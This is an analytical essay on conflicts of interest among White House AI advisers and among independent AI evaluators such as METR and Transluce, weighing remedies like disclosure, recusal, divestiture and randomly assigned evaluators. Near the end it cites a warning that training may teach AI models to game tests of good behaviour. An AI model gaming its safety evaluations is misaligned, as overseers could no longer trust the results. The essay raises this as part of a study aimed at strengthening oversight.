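Sacks has continued to comment on AI policy. In June he welcomed a change to an executive order that shortened a voluntary review of advanced AI models from 90 days to 30. He called it a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The shorter review could be worth a lot to AI companies and their shareholders, but it could also be good policy.

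The move may have made it easier to justify his investments. A special government employee on a federal advisory committee can receive a waiver if the need for that person's services outweighs the conflict. According to Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*, officials consider how much money the person could gain or lose and whether a similarly qualified person without the interest is available. An adviser with a very large stake could therefore qualify if nobody else knew as much.

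The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. A group like this could turn a modest bias in each member into a large bias in its recommendations. Suppose a panel of 13 decides on a proposal by majority vote, members vote independently, and a financial stake raises each member's chance of voting yes from 50 to 60 percent. The proposal passes about 52 percent of the time if one member has a stake and about 75 percent of the time if 12 do. Real members influence one another, so the effect could be larger or smaller. An ethics review that considers each member separately would miss this combined effect.

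### Three advisers and one decision

Suppose three people advise a government on a decision that would raise the value of AI shares by 5 percent.

| Adviser | AI shares | Total wealth | Shares as a percentage of wealth | Gain from the decision | Gain as a percentage of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $14,000 | $500,000 | 2.8% | $700 | 0.14% |
| B | $2 million | $4 million | 50% | $100,000 | 2.5% |
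| C | $4 million | $200 million | 2% | $200,000 | 0.1% |

C has the most to gain in dollars and A the least. As a percentage of wealth, B has by far the most to gain and C the least.

A could take part under the $15,000 exemption if the shares were listed. C would need a waiver and might get one on the reasoning the White House applied to Sacks, because C's stake is 2 percent of C's wealth, well below the 3.8 percent in Sacks's case. Both might therefore advise on the decision, although C would gain nearly 300 times as much as A.

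If money matters only in proportion to wealth, C's $200,000 is like $500 to A, so C is slightly less tempted than A. But if bias grows with the dollar amount, as it seemed to among Indian rating agencies, C is the most worrying of the three. And if even a small stake is enough to bias someone, as some of the gift experiments suggest, all three might be about equally biased. We can't tell from the evidence which of these is right for AI advisers.

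An ethics office could deal with this uncertainty by setting two limits and excluding anyone who exceeds either one. For example, the limits might be a gain of $5,000 and a gain of 1 percent of the adviser's wealth. A would meet both limits, B would exceed both, and C would exceed only the dollar limit. Where to set the limits would still be a matter of judgment, but using both would exclude wealthy advisers who stand to gain a lot, as well as advisers whose gains are small in dollars but matter a great deal to them.

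### Declare small interests, but to whom?

Research best supports a low threshold for declaring interests, because small gifts and meals can influence decisions. A low threshold would also cost little to run, since a government has few enough AI advisers for an ethics office to read every declaration. Requiring advisers to declare any interest in an AI company, whatever its value, would be practical and would cover shares in start-ups that nobody can value reliably.

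Publishing the declarations is harder to justify as a way to reduce bias, because disclosure has sometimes made advisers exaggerate more. But it lets outsiders check the government's reasoning. Neither Sacks nor Elon Musk, who was also a special government employee in 2025, had to publish his financial disclosure. Readers of Sacks's waiver could therefore see what percentage of his assets was in crypto companies, but not what the assets were worth. A House bill, *H.R. 2455* (2025), proposed releasing the disclosures of certain special government employees and enforcing the 130-day limit.

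The EU's AI Act is stricter about the scientific panel that helps enforce it. Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems and must publicly declare their interests. The Act doesn't exempt ties below a certain value, which fits the evidence that the kind of tie can matter more than the amount. But the independence rule excludes many people who have recently built the most advanced systems.

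### When should an adviser step aside?

Recusal rules could be based on how much money an adviser might gain or lose from a decision, instead of the value of the adviser's holdings. This measure follows most closely from the definition of a stake, but hardly any research has tested whether it predicts bias better than the others.

It also requires a forecast, and nobody knows beforehand whether an executive order will raise AI shares by 5 percent or not at all. Private shares also have no daily price. An ethics office could instead use a few standard assumptions, such as 1 percent for a minor rule, 5 percent for a major one and 20 percent for a decision about a single company. Even at 1 percent, C would gain $40,000 and B $20,000, both above a $5,000 limit. To avoid the problem of the 400 small holdings, the office should add up all the adviser's AI investments, including any share of a fund's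 profits.

Someone other than the adviser should decide when the limit applies. In early 2025 the White House told NBC News that Musk had committed to recusing himself from potential conflicts, but no public waiver set out which matters he could work on, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he was keeping the promise. The public could at least read and criticise Sacks's waiver.

Recusal works best for narrow conflicts. An adviser who owns shares in one chip company can leave the room when the government discusses that company's export licence. But someone with investments across the industry would have to leave nearly every meeting about AI.

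### Selling private shares

For a broad role like the one Sacks held, selling the shares makes more sense. Senate-confirmed officials often have to do this. In one agreement filed with the Office of Government Ethics, a nominee promised to sell the listed holdings within 90 days of confirmation and to stay out of matters affecting each company until then, unless a waiver or exemption applied.

Private shares are harder to sell because there may be few buyers and the company may have a right to block the sale. If B's $2 million of AI shares were private and B could sell them quickly only at a 30 percent discount, taking the job would cost B $600,000. Few people would accept that for a temporary post. A government could allow more time for the sale and keep B away from decisions about AI companies until it was complete, but it would then go without B's advice on those decisions for longer.

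Divestiture removes the gain from future price rises, but it is less clear how much bias it removes, because an investor may stay loyal to founders she has backed for years and may expect to invest with them again. So it seems reasonable to require divestiture only for people with broad influence over AI policy, and to let specialists with narrower roles keep their shares and step aside when necessary. This distinction is a judgment about trade-offs, since no study has compared the two remedies for advisers.

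### Later jobs and later investments

The evidence for limits on future employment is somewhat better. Credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they later joined, but the hope of working somewhere in the industry also encouraged accuracy. A government could therefore bar an AI adviser, perhaps for a year, from joining a company whose contract or licence she had worked on, while leaving her free to work for others. Barring advisers from the whole industry would deter far more experts from advising, and existing federal restrictions have a small estimated effect on leniency.

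Such a ban would have done little about Sacks, who never left his firm. For a working investor, the prospect of a future deal raises the same concern as the prospect of a future job. Warren asked whether Sacks or his funds had acquired new crypto interests since the waiver, which is a sensible thing to monitor. A rule could bar an adviser's firm, during his service and for a year afterwards, from buying into companies that his decisions had directly helped. No direct evidence shows that this would reduce bias, but it would close an obvious loophole in a rule that covered only existing shares.

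### Keeping the expertise

Warrington's argument about expertise is the strongest objection to all these restrictions. AI changes quickly, and people who fund or build new systems may know about problems that officials won't read about for months. Excluding them could lead to worse policy even if it made advice less biased. Many academics have industry ties too, so universities may not be able to supply enough independent replacements.

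An investor who has no say in the decision could still tell officials how long a safety review would delay a new model, and the officials could then check the estimate with a rival, a customer and an academic. This would work better for factual questions than for questions of strategy, where an expert's knowledge and opinions are harder to separate.

The officials may themselves come from the industry. Sacks's co-author on the AI Action Plan was Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office and a former executive at Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers. Past employment isn't the same as a current stake, but a government that wants independent advice on AI may have to train and pay its own experts, which takes years.

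## What should the evidence mean for people who evaluate AI systems?

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, an American nonprofit, worked at the AI developer Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so it would have passed a conflict-of-interest test based on the size of its fee. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and could remove confidential information from the published report, and one of the evaluators was reportedly discussing a job with the company.

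AI evaluators are people or organisations outside a developer that test its AI systems or review its safety claims. Anthropic uses METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the public has to rely on evaluators because some safety evidence could help criminals or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Anthropic expects evaluators to own no equity in the developer and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

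### Fees, free computing and access

Some leading evaluators earn little or nothing from fees. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses any from employees of the leading AI companies. Transluce, another American nonprofit, accepts such donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The donors attached no conditions, and by November 2026 Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations.

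Those percentages may understate the connection, because Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. The figures would leave out a gift from someone who had quit a month earlier with a large shareholding.

Thirty-two percent is more than twice the 15 percent of fees at which the international code for accountants can require an outside review. But a single client can withdraw a fee, whereas these donations come from individuals who may disagree with one another and with their employer. The pressure depends partly on the number of donors, which the percentage doesn't show.

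Free computing is also worth money. Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if METR sold them. METR uses them for research instead, so they don't pay anybody's salary. But they are part of its stake if METR would otherwise have to buy them or give up the research.

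| Tie to a developer | Value in dollars | Would a dollar threshold catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for an evaluation | The fee, plus profit on any future work | Yes, except for the future work |
| Free tokens | What the evaluator would otherwise have paid | Only if the rule counts them |
| Shares held by staff or family | Market price, or a guess if unlisted | Yes, if large enough |
| Donations from a developer's employees | The amount given | Yes, if the rule covers donors |
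| A donor's own AI shares | Often large, but the evaluator doesn't own them | No |
| Past job | None, unless the person kept shares or is owed money | Rarely |
| Possible future job | The extra pay, once there is an offer | Rarely |
| Access to models, data and staff | No market price | No |
| Friendship | None | No |

Access may matter more than anything else in the table. Suppose donors pay for an evaluator's four projects a year, and two of them need one developer's permission. The developer provides none of the evaluator's revenue, so its client importance is zero, but it could stop half the evaluator's work. Gyges similarly points out that Anthropic could remove METR from its offices if it disliked METR's results.

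Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." The drug-company research suggests that such relationships can matter apart from money, although those studies were about sales representatives, who were trying to win doctors over.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a less direct tie. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if evaluators of BP and Shell had similar backing.

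Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A damning report that cut the share price by 1 percent would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. The evaluator would lose nothing directly, but might worry about losing next year's gift. But the donor might also fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and so be keener to fund an evaluator that reports alarming results. The studies of doctors, auditors and analysts didn't measure how a donor's investments affect the people who receive the donations, so we can only guess at the size and direction of this effect.

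### What AEF-1 forbids and what it discloses

Evaluators have a common standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Some organisations that apply the standard therefore also helped write it.

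*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several provisions of AEF-1. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." For other interests, the quoted provisions require disclosure. Evaluators use a checklist to report whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and they must disclose any equity stake that a competitor holds in them. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy.

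None of these provisions depends on a dollar amount, which fits the evidence, because it doesn't identify a sum at which bias begins. But the evaluators' own policies can still depend on size. Transluce removes people from evaluations of a developer if they, their spouse or a dependant has a "significant financial interest" in it, and its policy doesn't define "significant." American judges had the same difficulty with the word "substantial" before 1974.

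The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It asks developers not to use organisations they own, govern or do other significant business with. That last condition resembles the limits on auditors' consulting work, and could exclude a consulting company that sells the developer many other services. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

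### Job talks, past jobs and competitors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's most persuasive criticism is that AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

He reports that this happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own process disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But the checklist didn't cover the prospect of a job, which is one of the better-documented sources of bias. Credit analysts, for example, inflated the ratings of companies they later joined.

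Disclosing the talks warned readers of a risk but didn't show whether the talks had affected the report. METR's staff at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny, so one member could have had considerable influence. Taking that person off the assessment when the talks began would have been safer if METR had somebody else with the same skills.

The evidence on past jobs is weaker. Bak-Coleman cites a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered it, and a co-author of a Transluce evaluation of an OpenAI model who had earlier consulted for the company. Former employees may feel loyal, or they may have left because they disliked how the company was run. They also know things about the developer that an outsider would take months to learn. It therefore seems reasonable to require evaluators to disclose past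 work, but not to recuse themselves unless they still own shares. The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months, and an evaluator could easily use the same period.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. His example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess OpenAI from the inside. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

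In Bak-Coleman's example, Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, rather than Goodfire owning shares in Anthropic, so a harsh report on OpenAI would not automatically make Goodfire richer. Goodfire might still want to please Anthropic, which could invest more later. The votes on drug panels give this worry little support, but panel members with competitor ties often had ties to several companies, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly for the same customers. Bak-Coleman describes a sensible compromise used by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose guideline panels let a member with a competitor tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

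Family ties are another gap. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company she runs, and argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal the conflict. A rule could easily cover siblings and parents, though evaluators would have to ask these relatives what investments they hold.

### The evaluators' replies

Evaluators had addressed some of these criticisms before Bak-Coleman made them. METR had refused cash from developers, and under the conflict policy he quotes, it considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment." People involved in the Forum responded to his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticised in his second.

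The best reply may be METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found problems with the size and framing of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It expected Anthropic to revise the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

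This makes it hard to believe that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. But both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic. METR may well have been right. An evaluator could also criticise the reasoning freely and still lean towards the developer on the final verdict. Nobody can yet tell which happened, because there is no independent measure of the risk.

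Redactions make METR's judgment harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions except those it notes.

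### Laws that would require evaluation

AI evaluation is still mostly voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. These could bring evaluators many more paying customers. Developers already choose the outside companies that assess them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. If developers could still choose under mandatory audits, a reputation for leniency might become valuable to evaluators, as it was for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

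Proposals in the US Congress differ on who would evaluate AI systems. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers could then no longer hire or fire their evaluators, but evaluators could still hope for a better-paid job at the developer. The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal regulator and set up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards. Evaluators have more room for judgment, and therefore for bias, when they have no fixed standard to apply.

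The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators work without a licence. Licensing would let a regulator punish a dishonest evaluator by revoking its licence. But it could also keep out small nonprofits, and Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they could have lost their certificates.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be. A badly designed system of outside evaluation could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that such a system could do more to protect AI companies than people, presumably because a favourable report from a friendly evaluator would reassure everyone.

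### Capping one developer's share

A cap would stop an evaluator from depending on one developer for too much of its revenue. The 15 percent test for accountants is an obvious model, but AI has few large developers. Transluce's policy lists seven as examples. An evaluator funded only by those seven could meet a 15 percent cap only if each provided between 10 and 15 percent of its income, because any six could provide at most 90 percent. A specialist who wanted to study one company closely would need other income to comply.

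The audit research doesn't much support a cap either, since auditors were often stricter with their more important clients. But fear of lawsuits may explain that, and an evaluator who publishes a voluntary review is probably less likely to be sued. A requirement to publish each developer's share of revenue, including the value of tokens and employees' donations, would be easier to meet than a cap. It would also give researchers the data to test whether dependence leads to bias.

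### Pooling the money

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. Suppose seven developers each pay $10 million a year, and one evaluator receives $7 million from the fund. If one developer left over a report and the fund cut every grant by the same percentage, the evaluator would lose $1 million. If that developer had paid the evaluator directly, it could have withdrawn all $7 million.

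A pool therefore weakens any single developer's threat, but evaluators still depend on the industry. They would have little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but might still hesitate to recommend that all developers slow down. The drug-panel votes fit this distinction between ties to one company and ties to several.

Who controls the grants matters as much as who pays for them. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum describes outside assessments as helpful "in appropriate contexts," which leaves its members considerable freedom to decide when they want one. If the Forum could also refuse to renew a grant, a harsh evaluator might still worry about next year's funding. The pool would be more useful if people with no connection to the developers awarded fixed grants lasting several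 years.

### Shares and waiting periods

A ban on shares is the easiest remedy to justify. Federal officials deal with thousands of companies, so they need an exemption for small holdings, but an evaluator may work with fewer than ten developers. Selling shares in so few companies would be a minor sacrifice for most evaluators, except for former employees whose unlisted shares are hard to sell. Until they sold, these former employees could work on other developers' systems, although owning a competitor's shares might give them a reason to be harsh. A simple rule would bar evaluators from owning shares in any leading developer and exempt diversified funds.

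No study has tested a ban on financial stakes for AI evaluators. The case for a ban is that it costs little and stops evaluators from profiting directly from their verdicts, even if the bias from a $1,000 holding turns out to be small.

Waiting periods before a new job have greater drawbacks. Nonprofits and governments usually can't match the pay at a leading AI developer, and some talented people may accept less partly because the work could lead to a better job later. Banning evaluators from joining any developer for two years would put off many of these people. As with government advisers, the evidence better supports a narrower rule that bars evaluators from joining a developer they have assessed in the past year and requires them to immediately report any approach from that developer.

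### Assigning evaluators

The best evidence supports having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, although the Gujarat experiment combined this with other changes. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would also handle accreditation and funding, so it could combine some of the same changes. It would not need to know how much bias a given amount of money causes, because evaluators would not get more work by being lenient.

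Random assignment requires a large enough pool of evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and only some of them work on evaluations. If just three teams in the world could assess a particular risk, each would work with the same developers repeatedly, no matter who made the assignments. The teams might become friendly with the developers' staff, and a developer could still offer them jobs.

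The assigned team also needs access. A textile plant can't easily hide its chimney from an inspector, but a developer can withhold data that an evaluator doesn't know exists. It could also give full access to a team it liked and only the legal minimum to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received workspace, equipment and the use of internal tools at Anthropic. Granting that access was Anthropic's decision. For assignment to work as it did in Gujarat, a law or binding contract would have to guarantee the same access to whichever team the clearinghouse chose.

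### Repeating the tests

Repeat checks would work well for some AI evaluations. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks, a second team can give the same version of the model the same tasks. A result of 70 would suggest that the first team made a mistake or misreported its results. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, since a later one might behave differently.

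Whether 40 out of 100 is dangerous is a separate question. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also warns that training may teach models to game the tests of good behaviour that companies report. If so, two honest evaluators could repeat such a test and get the same reassuring result.

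Paying evaluators for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would run into the same problem. If an evaluator judges the chance of a catastrophe to be low, several uneventful years won't show whether the true chance was 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

A second opinion is a better way to check such judgments. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, which can make motivated reasoning easier. Two teams with different funders could study the same confidential material separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly wants developers to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. If the team with closer ties to the developer were consistently more reassuring, that would be a warning sign. It wouldn't prove bias, because people who think AI is fairly safe may also be more willing to work closely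 with its developers.
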